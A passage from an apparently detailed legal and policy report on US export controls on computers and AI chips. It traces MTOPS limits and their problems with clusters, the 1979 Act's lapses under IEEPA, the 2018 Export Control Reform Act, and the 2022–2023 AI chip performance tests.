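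The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover the foreign availability of comparable computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. The law did not make the increase depend on the report's conclusions. In January 2001, President Clinton said he favored ending the computer controls but was keeping them because of this law. In May 2003, the House rejected an attempt to repeal it, 217 to 207.

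### An ordinary processor overtakes the limits

In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that fall. The new chip's rating would have been 31 times the 1992 limit of 195 MTOPS. A computer with one of these chips would have exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers in tier 3, and a computer with two would also have exceeded the limit for civilian buyers.

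The administration had already raised the civilian limit to 20,000 MTOPS in February 2000. But a server with four of the new chips would reach about 24,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. In August, the administration raised the limit for all tier 3 buyers to 28,000 MTOPS, just above the performance of those machines.

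The administration had based the limit on what companies were about to sell, and GAO objected that it had not done the rest of the work Congress required. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found that the president's report listed only 22 applications and did not assess how specific uses would affect US security. The Defense Department replied that the examples were only illustrations, because military work that benefits from computing was "almost ubiquitous" and much of it could run on almost any machine.

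Computing power could become widely available and still have military value. Engineers had used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS to design the F-22 fighter, about a quarter of the performance that mass-market processors later offered. Foreign availability therefore showed that a control would probably fail, but not that the sale was harmless.

The same thing happened with Intel's Itanium chip, which was rated at about 6,500 MTOPS. A popular server configuration with 32 of them reached 190,000, and in January 2002 the Bush administration raised the tier 3 limit from 85,000 to that figure. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis before such changes. BIS adjusted the rules again in December 2003, allowing computers up to 190,000 MTOPS to go to most destinations without a license or an exception. It announced the change in *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

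In January 2003, the administration moved away from performance limits for general-purpose microprocessors. Exporters then needed a license for chips above 6,500 MTOPS only if the chips were going to countries that the US had designated as supporters of terrorism, or to military users or for military uses in countries such as China and Russia. They could sell the chips to civilian buyers in China for civilian use without a license.

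### Clusters

All of these limits applied to individual computers, but buyers could link several smaller computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. *High-Performance Computing* (1994), a paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, identified the problem early. Mass-market processors were so small that a person could carry hundreds in a suitcase, and manufacturers were already building supercomputers from them. The paper considered software the harder part, because the hardware was "all but useless" without software to manage it, and Intel had spent hundreds of person-years learning to manage its parallel machines.

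By 2000, that obstacle had largely disappeared. Commerce's own technical advisory committee had reported that clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because a country could buy uncontrolled computers and combine them into a machine that the United States would not license. Its report showed one cluster at Clemson University and another at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

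GAO relied heavily on an analysis from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Linking computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and the system software was widely available. The Livermore analysts warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." The House committee under Christopher Cox found that Chinese users were clustering less powerful machines, and judged in *High Performance Computers* (1999) that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work.

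The objection had limits, some of which GAO acknowledged. Clusters delivered at most about a third of the performance of the best parallel supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos said clusters were harder to operate than to build, although officials at Livermore pointed out that countries with plentiful skilled labor could do much of the operating work by hand. Some problems cannot be divided into parts that run at the same time, and battlefield systems may need answers faster than a cluster can exchange data. A limit on individual machines could still prevent a country from doing such work, but nobody had established how much of it was militarily important.

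GAO listed 12 alternatives without testing whether any was feasible. The government could count processors, but the industry did not agree on what counted as one. It could rate a computer by how many processors the machine could hold, which would catch buyers who added chips after delivery but not those who linked whole machines. Controls on networking equipment would address clusters more directly, but factories around the world made the equipment cheaply. Remote monitoring would need the buyer's cooperation and could not show what a computer was calculating.

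Commerce and Defense generally accepted the criticism of MTOPS and the finding on clusters. They rejected GAO's proposal for an expert panel, saying officials were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents to support this. Commerce argued that the best response was to make sure US forces and defense companies kept their own access to advanced computers. After GAO's 2002 report, the State Department also said clusters had made limits on supercomputer sales less effective, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. Supercomputer Export Restrictions*.

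In 2001, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further, arguing that no single number could measure the performance of networked machines and calling for an end to the computer controls. Defenders of MTOPS replied that it gave exporters and officials a common, stable standard, and that an imperfect measure was better than none. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported both positions without choosing between them.

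### Adjusted peak performance

The government kept a limit on computer performance but changed the formula for calculating it. In December 2005, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group that had succeeded COCOM in 1996, agreed on a measure called adjusted peak performance. BIS adopted it on April 24, 2006, in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

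The new measure counted only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind of arithmetic used in scientific simulation. The exporter multiplied the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a series of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result was in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second.

For example, a PowerPC 750 chip running at 800 megahertz could perform 0.8 billion such operations per second. Multiplying that by 0.3 gave 0.24 billion, or 0.00024 weighted teraflops. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, equivalent to 3,125 of these chips. A vector processor with the same peak rate would have counted for three times as much.

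BIS said in the Federal Register that leaving out short numbers removed the inflation in MTOPS scores and treated competing chip designs more equally. The agency wanted to focus on special-order machines, such as vector supercomputers and proprietary clusters, rather than commercial systems that anyone could buy. The formula did not stop a buyer from linking several ordinary computers that were each below the limit. It also gave no score to a chip that could not do 64-bit arithmetic, whereas TPP, the later measure for AI chips, counts operations on shorter numbers.

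President Bush reported to Congress that the 0.75 limit reflected the widespread availability of computing power abroad. GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that his report still did not fully address what the fiscal 1998 law required.

### The limits and their legal basis

The 1979 Act was in force for only some of these changes. When it lapsed, the president continued the regulations under IEEPA. The table lists the main limits, and its figures from 1996 on are for tier 3.

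| Date of decision | Limit | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | 32 million bits per second | Export Administration Act of 1969 |
| July 1984 | 48 million bits per second, agreed in COCOM | IEEPA |
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | IEEPA |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Probably the 1979 Act, in force until August |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS military; 7,000 civilian | IEEPA |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS military; 12,300 civilian | IEEPA |
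| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS civilian | IEEPA |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | IEEPA |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 1979 Act, revived in November 2000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | IEEPA |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | IEEPA |

The 1979 Act had also lapsed when Commerce adopted MTOPS in 1991. The executive branch therefore used emergency powers to change the formula both times and to create the country tiers. But Congress had put the duty to notify Commerce in a separate statute, which remained in force whether or not the 1979 Act did.

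## The lapse of the 1979 Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018

Congress wrote an expiry date into the 1979 Act and repeatedly failed to renew it in time. The 1969 Act had also lapsed, in 1976, and President Ford kept its controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and presidents then used it for the same purpose each time the 1979 Act lapsed.

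When the Act expired, the president found that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was an unusual and extraordinary threat to the United States, and he declared a national emergency on that basis. The declaration gave him power under IEEPA to regulate or prohibit exports in which a foreign country or its nationals had an interest. He ordered Commerce to keep applying the EAR, so exporters followed the same rules and applied to the same office as before.

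| Executive order under IEEPA | Next action by Congress | Length of gap |
|---|---|---|
| No. 12444, October 14, 1983 | Extension, December 5, 1983 | 7 weeks |
| No. 12470, March 30, 1984 | Extension, July 12, 1985 | 15 months |
| No. 12730, September 30, 1990 | Extension, March 27, 1993 | 2 years 6 months |
| No. 12923, June 30, 1994 | Extension, July 5, 1994 | 5 days |
| No. 12924, August 19, 1994 | Extension, November 13, 2000 | 6 years 3 months |
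| No. 13222, August 17, 2001 | Replacement, August 13, 2018 | 17 years |

The notes in the U.S. Code (2023) give the dates of the extensions. The Congressional Research Service dates the first order to December 20, 1983, but Congress had already extended the Act by then. The extension of November 2000 lasted nine months. In total, the Act was lapsed for about 27 of the 39 years between its signing and its repeal.

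### New controls under emergency powers

Presidents also changed rules other than computer limits during the gaps. During the lapse that began in 1990, the first Bush administration introduced "catch-all" controls, which apply to goods on no control list if the exporter knows the buyer will use them for chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Commerce first published the Entity List in 1997, during the next long gap, to tell exporters which foreign organizations were diverting goods to weapons programs. It later added organizations for other reasons, and by fiscal 2020 the list had 1,644 entries.

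The Obama administration reorganized the export control system during the last lapse. It wanted a single licensing agency and a single control list for military and dual-use goods. It achieved neither, but it moved many less sensitive military parts from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Between 2010 and 2018, the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56 percent and BIS's rose by 55 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The combined total fell from 104,133 applications to 71,294, partly because a new license exception covered many shipments to allies.

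### Penalties, secrecy and yearly renewal

While the 1979 Act was lapsed, the penalties for violating the EAR came from IEEPA. Congress raised the Act's penalties when it revived the law in November 2000, but the Act expired again the following August. Until October 2007, the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA was $50,000, which was small compared with the value of many shipments. Congress then raised it to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

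The lapse made it harder for Commerce to keep licensing information secret. Section 12(c) of the 1979 Act had protected the information that companies gave in license applications, such as the names of their customers. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records on request, but exempts records that another statute keeps confidential. Once section 12(c) expired, a newspaper or research group could argue that no such statute existed, because an executive order is not a statute.

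Under the National Emergencies Act, the emergency would end on its anniversary each year unless the president published a notice continuing it. The legal basis for US dual-use controls therefore depended on a notice every August for 17 years. Unusually, the threat named in these notices existed only because Congress had not renewed a statute.

### What the courts held

The courts mostly accepted the arrangement. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), the Ninth Circuit upheld convictions for exporting laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during the 1976 lapse. The defendants argued that the president could not use emergency powers to keep ordinary export rules in force. The court disagreed and declined to decide whether there was a real emergency. The case concerned the Trading with the Enemy Act, but the argument against using IEEPA this way was much the same.

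Two appeals courts also protected license data. The Eleventh Circuit ruled for Commerce in *Times Publishing Co. v. Department of Commerce* (2001), after Congress had revived the Act. The D.C. Circuit did the same in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), although the Act had lapsed again. It held that Commerce could withhold information from export license applications requested by a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons. The court considered the legislation as a whole, including IEEPA and the 2000 revival, and concluded that Congress had meant the information to stay confidential during a lapse.

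This reasoning relied on what Congress had probably intended, because the confidentiality clause was no longer in force. Congress evidently thought the point needed settling, and in December 2014 it passed a law, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Secs. 4614 to 4621* (2019), declaring that section 12(c)(1) qualified for the exemption. The declaration was due to expire after four years, and the 2018 Act replaced it four months before then.

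The government's position failed on a question of jurisdiction. Amendments to the 1979 Act had allowed companies to appeal certain Commerce sanctions directly to the D.C. Circuit. Micei International, a Macedonian company that had lost its export privileges, tried to do so during the Act's last lapse. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), the court held that it could not hear the appeal because only Congress can give a federal court jurisdiction, and the provision granting it had expired. A president could use IEEPA to continue the rules for exporters, but not every part of the statute.

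### How the 2018 Act repaired the system

Congress replaced the 1979 Act on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization law. That law also tightened the government's review of foreign investment in American companies, because members of Congress worried that Chinese buyers could use investment to acquire what they could not import. Edward Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the export bill would close gaps that could let artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors reach "potential adversaries such as Beijing."

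The Export Control Reform Act, in chapter 58 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, dealt with the weaknesses of the old arrangement. It has no expiry date, so the controls no longer depend on a declared national emergency. Section 4819 sets a civil penalty of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Act also authorizes BIS to make arrests and run undercover investigations.

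Section 4820(h) requires Commerce to keep license applications, licenses and related records confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Commerce cannot use this rule to withhold information from Congress. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee may request a license application, but the committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

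### Policy: section 4811

Section 4811 begins by restating the national security and foreign policy purposes of the 1979 Act in nearly the same words. It also requires officials to give full consideration to the economic effects before using export controls. Congress dropped the 1979 Act's third purpose, preventing shortages at home.

The 2018 Act also lists more specific aims, including keeping items out of weapons programs and terrorist acts, preserving US military superiority, strengthening the defense industrial base and protecting human rights. Under section 4811(3), national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, and officials must keep checking whether the controls are damaging that leadership. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act was the first US export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national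 security.

Some of these aims conflict. A ban on selling a product to China may preserve a military advantage but deprive the product's American maker of revenue that pays for research. Congress also stated that controls work best when several countries adopt them, and that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. It said the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific US interests, but did not prohibit them.

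Under section 4811(11), officials may use the Act's authority only to further "all of the objectives" in the ten preceding paragraphs. The more plausible reading is that officials must pursue these objectives together across the system as a whole. Read literally, the provision would require every control to serve every objective, which few controls could do. The literal reading would give an exporter a strong argument against almost any unilateral control, but the limits on judicial review make it hard to raise that argument in court.

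### Items and activities: section 4812

Section 4812 gives the President two powers. The first covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States." Congress left this phrase undefined, as it had in the law behind the Soviet pipeline dispute, but it settled part of that dispute by stating that the power applies to foreign persons as well as Americans. The President must also impose these controls regardless of the kind of transaction, so a company cannot avoid them by transferring technology through a joint venture instead of a sale.

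The second power covers the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, even if they export nothing. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone who is in the United States. This power applies only to activities relating to specific:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons
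- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

The EAR already restricted American support for the first five. The sixth was new in 2018 and originally covered only "foreign military intelligence services." Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, told a congressional commission in 2019 that an American who helped a Chinese military intelligence agency operate a commercial satellite would need permission even if no controlled goods, software or technology changed hands. He warned that BIS would have to define such services carefully to avoid restricting too much. Others replied that China deliberately mixes civilian and military work, so a narrow definition would be easy to evade.

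Congress broadened the category in December 2022 by changing the wording to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services," which brings in police forces and civilian spy agencies, as the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* records. The sponsors wanted to stop Americans from helping foreign agencies spy on dissidents and journalists, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Has New Authorities to Impose Controls over Activities of US Persons*. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in July 2024 the Commerce and State Departments proposed rules to restrict such support, along with a new control on exports of AI-based facial recognition technology.

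Section 4812(a)(2) covers activities related to six subjects, and neither computing nor artificial intelligence is one of them. An American engineer who advises a foreign AI company without transferring any controlled item does not come under the section just because the work is about AI. BIS would have to connect the work to one of the six subjects, for example by showing that it supports a foreign intelligence service, or else find an item that someone is exporting, reexporting or transferring.

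### Commerce's powers: section 4813

Section 4813(a) lists sixteen tasks for the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the other departments. The first two give the control list and the Entity List a permanent statutory basis. Others cover licenses and their conditions, inspections, information companies must supply, and notices BIS sends to individual exporters. The last is a broad power to take any other action that no law prohibits, as long as the action is necessary to carry out the Act.

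The Secretary may also create license exceptions, and BIS can withdraw them. In April 2020, BIS ended an exception for civilian buyers in China, Russia, Venezuela and 20 other countries, on the grounds that these countries were increasingly combining civilian and military technology development. American companies then needed licenses for many sales they had previously made without them, based on what they knew about the buyer.

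The 2018 Act required less on foreign availability than the 1979 Act had. Commerce must have a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign product is available in large enough quantities to make a US control ineffective, and the process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity." Congress did not specify the mechanism, so Commerce could respond by asking the other country to adopt the same control. Under the 1979 Act, a finding of foreign availability could oblige the government to approve a license or eventually drop a control.

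Export controls no longer depend on IEEPA, but Section 4813(b) keeps some of that law's limits. Presidents still generally may not use the controls to restrict humanitarian donations or the flow of informational materials such as publications and films.

Under sections 4813(d) and (e), US persons need a license to support the design, production, use or repair of the items listed in section 4813(d), or to perform services relating to them, and Commerce may notify individuals of this requirement. Commerce must refuse a license if the activity would make a material contribution to one of those items. But the list names only the first five subjects in section 4812, and Congress did not add foreign military, security or intelligence services to it in 2022. It is therefore less clear whether Commerce may send individual notices about support for such services. To do so, it would probably have to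 rely on section 4812 and the general power at the end of section 4813(a).

Section 4815 sets out the procedure for licenses and bans fees. When departments disagreed over a license, the Commerce official who chairs the first committee could previously decide alone, subject to appeal. Some observers thought this gave the Defense Department's objections too little weight. Section 4822 now allows the committee to decide by majority vote in cases about certain jet engine technology, commercial communication satellites, and emerging or foundational technology.

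Despite these powers, the government requires licenses for only a small part of US trade. In 2019, exports that needed a license were worth $6.3 billion, or 0.4 percent of the total. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible items and denied about 1 percent, but companies often do not apply when they expect a refusal.

### Emerging and foundational technologies: section 4817

The control list works best for products whose military uses officials already understand. Section 4817 is meant to catch technologies earlier, by requiring the President to run a regular process, involving several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational."

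Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would stop it from spreading. They may use classified information, but the process must include a period for public comment, which Commerce can usually omit when it issues export rules.

Once the government has identified a technology, Commerce must establish "appropriate controls." It can choose how strict they are, but with some exceptions it must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including those under only an arms embargo, such as China. The State Department must also propose that the relevant international groups adopt the control. If a group has not done so after three years, the government may decide whether to keep the control unilaterally.

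To protect some ordinary business, Congress did not oblige Commerce to require a license when an American company sells a finished product with the technology it normally supplies to customers, or when it contributes to an industry standard. Commerce may still choose to require one.

Section 4817(b) also allows "interim controls," such as informing a person that an export needs a license. Commerce could therefore act by letter before writing a full rule. The text is less clear about whether Commerce can act before the public comment period. The controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which requires public comment. This suggests that identification must come first. But an interim control is of limited use in an urgent case if the government must first announce the technology and wait for comments. The question matters for AI models because section 4817 was used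 against one in June 2026.

Another difficulty is the word "technology" in section 4817, because the Act treats software and commodities as separate kinds of item. BIS has nevertheless used the section for all three.

### How far Commerce has used section 4817

In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence, microprocessors, advanced computing, robotics and biotechnology. Some of these covered whole industries. Companies urged BIS to keep any controls narrow, and by late 2019 BIS was reportedly planning to control particular items instead of broad categories.

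The Congressional Research Service listed about a dozen resulting controls up to June 2021, including controls on certain algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, software for making the masks used in the most advanced chip production, and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometer chips. The United States had agreed on nearly all of them with other governments, mostly in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The main exception was software specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery, which BIS controlled unilaterally in January 2020. Some of the controls had been under discussion before BIS began its own process.

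BIS made even slower progress on foundational technologies. It did not ask for comments on how to define them until August 2020, two years after the Act became law, and ten months later the Congressional Research Service listed no controls on them. In 2022, BIS stopped trying to distinguish emerging from foundational technologies and began calling them all "section 1758 technologies," after the section's number in the original law. That August, it added controls on four more technologies that Wassenaar members had agreed to control, including software for designing advanced chips.

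Some members of Congress and the House Republicans' China Task Force complained that BIS was identifying technologies too slowly. They argued that the delay also weakened the review of foreign investment, because the government's power to examine some investments depends on whether the American company works with a "critical technology." If BIS had not identified a technology, an investor might acquire a stake in the company developing it without the scrutiny Congress had intended.

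The law caused part of the delay because it requires consultation among departments, public comment and an assessment of each control's likely effect. Working with other countries also fits the preference for multilateral controls in section 4811. But Congress had allowed interim controls for urgent cases, and by mid-2021 BIS had made little visible use of section 4817 for artificial intelligence beyond the imagery software.

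### Procedure and review: section 4821

Like section 13 of the 1979 Act, section 4821 exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general federal law on rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore cannot sue under that law to argue that a rule is arbitrary or that Commerce ignored the evidence.

There are two exceptions. Before it imposes a civil penalty, Commerce must offer a hearing on a formal record before an administrative law judge. In anti-boycott cases, the company can also ask a court to review the result under the ordinary procedure, a right Congress did not extend to other export penalties.

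Exporters may still have some routes to court. Judges have usually been reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, or claims that an official plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave him. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit heard an exporter's case despite the 1979 Act's limits on judicial review. A Commerce official had overturned an administrative law judge's ruling for the exporter, and the court held that the Act gave him no power to do so. Such claims are narrow, because an exporter would have to show that Commerce lacked the power to act, not just that it used its power badly.

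Congress relies more on its own oversight. Before amending the EAR, the President must notify one committee in each chamber and explain the reasons. The committees can object, but Congress must pass a law to block an amendment.

### Continuity and repeal: section 4826

Section 4826 kept existing regulations, orders, licenses and other decisions in force until the government changed them under the new Act. It covered those made under the 1979 Act "as continued in effect" under IEEPA, so Congress accepted the emergency arrangement in the text of the law. Pending applications and court cases continued as before.

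This clause also preserved rules that the 2018 Act does not specifically require. The 1979 Act had required licenses for police equipment, for example, and limited exports of western red cedar and of horses by sea. Congress repealed those provisions, but the regulations remained. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch could now change these regulations without new legislation.

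Congress removed some of the old limits on the executive. Foreign policy controls no longer expire after a year, and the President no longer has to report to Congress to extend them. Congress also dropped the list of militarily critical technologies that had resulted from the Bucy report. GAO had found in 2013 that the Defense Department was no longer updating the list and officials were not using it for licensing.

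| | 1979 Act | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | September 30, 1983, with later extensions | None |
| Purposes | National security, foreign policy and domestic shortages | National security and foreign policy, including the industrial base, technological leadership and human rights |
| Foreign availability | Could require approval of a license or an end to a control, unless the President found a security risk | Commerce must assess it and have a way to respond |
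| Emerging technology | No separate process; a list of militarily critical technologies | Section 4817 |
| US persons | Regulations could cover the financing, transport and other servicing of exports | Activities in six fields, even without an export |
| Review | Mostly exempt; applicants could sue over missed deadlines | Mostly exempt; hearings on civil penalties, and court review of boycott penalties |

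Three sections of the 1979 Act survived the repeal, as the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* (2020) shows. All three concern sanctions, and none provides a general power to license exports:

- Section 11A, now section 4611, allows sanctions on foreign companies that violate multilateral export controls. Congress added it after the Toshiba and Kongsberg case.
- Section 11B, now section 4612, provides for sanctions on Americans and foreigners who trade improperly in missile equipment or technology.
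- Section 11C, now section 4613, provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly help certain countries or groups acquire chemical or biological weapons.

Congress told the President to use IEEPA, an emergency powers law, to implement the repeal. The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that he must also use IEEPA to carry out the nonproliferation sanctions that remain from the 1979 Act.

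## The chip classifications of 2022 and 2023

Four years after Congress passed the 2018 Act, BIS used the control list to put a performance limit on individual AI chips. Its rule of October 7, 2022, created two entries, which took effect on October 21. ECCN 3A090 covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, and 4A090 covered computers, assemblies and components containing at least one such chip.

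BIS controlled the new items mainly for "regional stability," one of the EAR's standing reasons for control. At first the license requirement applied only to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It exempted deemed exports, so a US company did not need a license under this provision to share chip technology with a Chinese engineer on its American staff. No international group had agreed to the control, but BIS said it would replace it with a multilateral control if a relevant group adopted one.

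### The military rationale

BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China also used advanced computing to do calculations for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and used AI tools to monitor and track its citizens.

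These concerns match purposes that Congress wrote into section 4811 of the 2018 Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) cites the policy of restricting items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, as well as the aims of keeping items out of weapons programs and protecting human rights.

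In the 1990s, BIS required licenses for many computers only when the buyer was military. It chose a list-based control for these chips because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and companies on one side and the armed forces and defense industry on the other. Under such a policy, an exporter can rarely tell where a chip will end up. The drawback is that a Chinese hospital or game studio needs a license on the same terms as a weapons laboratory.

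Some companies doubted that the chips mattered much to the Chinese military, which relies mainly on older chips made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that some weapons did not need the most advanced chips but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons needed them.

The rule took effect before BIS had considered public comments. For the chipmaking equipment in the same rule, BIS explained that it had not used section 4817, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, because that section requires notice and comment and the need was urgent. BIS relied instead on its ordinary power over the control list, so one of the most important technology controls since 2018 did not go through the law's special process for new technologies.

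### The first test

Under the 2022 text, a chip fell within 3A090 if it met two conditions:

- It could send and receive data to and from other chips at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connections to volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents without power, did not count.
- Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

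The first condition matters because the largest AI models are too big to train on one chip. Developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually. If the connections are slow, the chips are idle more of the time.

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. They could leave out the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

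BIS also created a lower tier, 3A991.p, for chips with at least 8 TOPS or connections of at least 150 gigabytes per second. It controlled these chips only for anti-terrorism reasons. Those controls required a license for exports to Iran, Syria or North Korea, but not to China.

### The A800 and H800

The limits closely fitted the A100, which Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had introduced in 2020. By Nvidia's published specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 far exceeded the limit on processing power and had connections of 900 gigabytes per second.

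The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. In November 2022 it announced the A800 for the Chinese market, with the A100's processing power but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. The 2022 text also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600, so a chip with a limit that customers could switch off would still have been controlled. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The H800 followed in 2023. Nvidia again cut the connections to 400 and sharply reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, but did not change the short-number arithmetic used in AI.

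Good engineers could work around the slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues at the company, explains that DeepSeek avoided one common way of dividing a model among chips during training because it was inefficient over the slower connections. The company also gave each server eight fast network links to compensate. The control affected how DeepSeek built its system but did not stop the company from training a competitive model on chips Nvidia had sold lawfully.

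### The October 2023 revision

BIS announced a new test in October 2023, effective November 17, after concluding that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It removed the connection-speed condition from 3A090 and judged chips by their processing power and size. In one reply to public comments, BIS said it had kept the connection-speed condition, but the revised entry does not contain it.

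The new measure of processing power is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of such computations. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

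For most chips this gives about the same result as the 2022 calculation. BIS changed the wording because companies had complained that "operation" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The old entry had separate rules for artificial neurons, analog units and other unusual designs, while the new one refers only to digital processing units.

The second measure is performance density:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

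A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and are used in more advanced processes. A company therefore cannot lower its chip's calculated density by adding a cheap die made with an older process.

BIS added density to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 6. If the manufacturer divides it into three chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 and the same density. The revised entry covers all three, which a limit on TPP alone would miss.

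| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Paragraph .a was for the most powerful data-center chips. Paragraph .b was for weaker ones that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both, whatever its performance density.

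A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is unrestricted only if its performance density is below 1.6. At a TPP of 2,400, that requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, nearly twice the area of the H100's die. A chip just below 2,400 only needs a density below 3.2, so 750 square millimeters is enough. A designer who wants to offer China as much processing power as possible without a license therefore has a strong reason to aim for a TPP just under 2,400 on a large die.

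BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China to most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, partly to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries.

### How six chips compare

The table applies both tests to Nvidia's published or widely reported specifications. The A100 and H100 figures are for the versions with the fastest connections. "Outside" means only that 3A090 does not cover the chip, and another control could still require a license.

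| Chip | Connections (GB/s) | TPP | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | About 64 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Outside | 3A090.a |

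The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate computations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, and dividing that by its die area of 826 square millimeters gives a density of 6.04. The chip exceeds the TPP limit by 4 percent and the density limit by 2 percent.

The H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the exporter multiplies this figure by the bit length, 8, without doubling it again, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters. The A800 and H800 have the same scores as the chips they are based on, and both came under control once connection speed was no longer a criterion.

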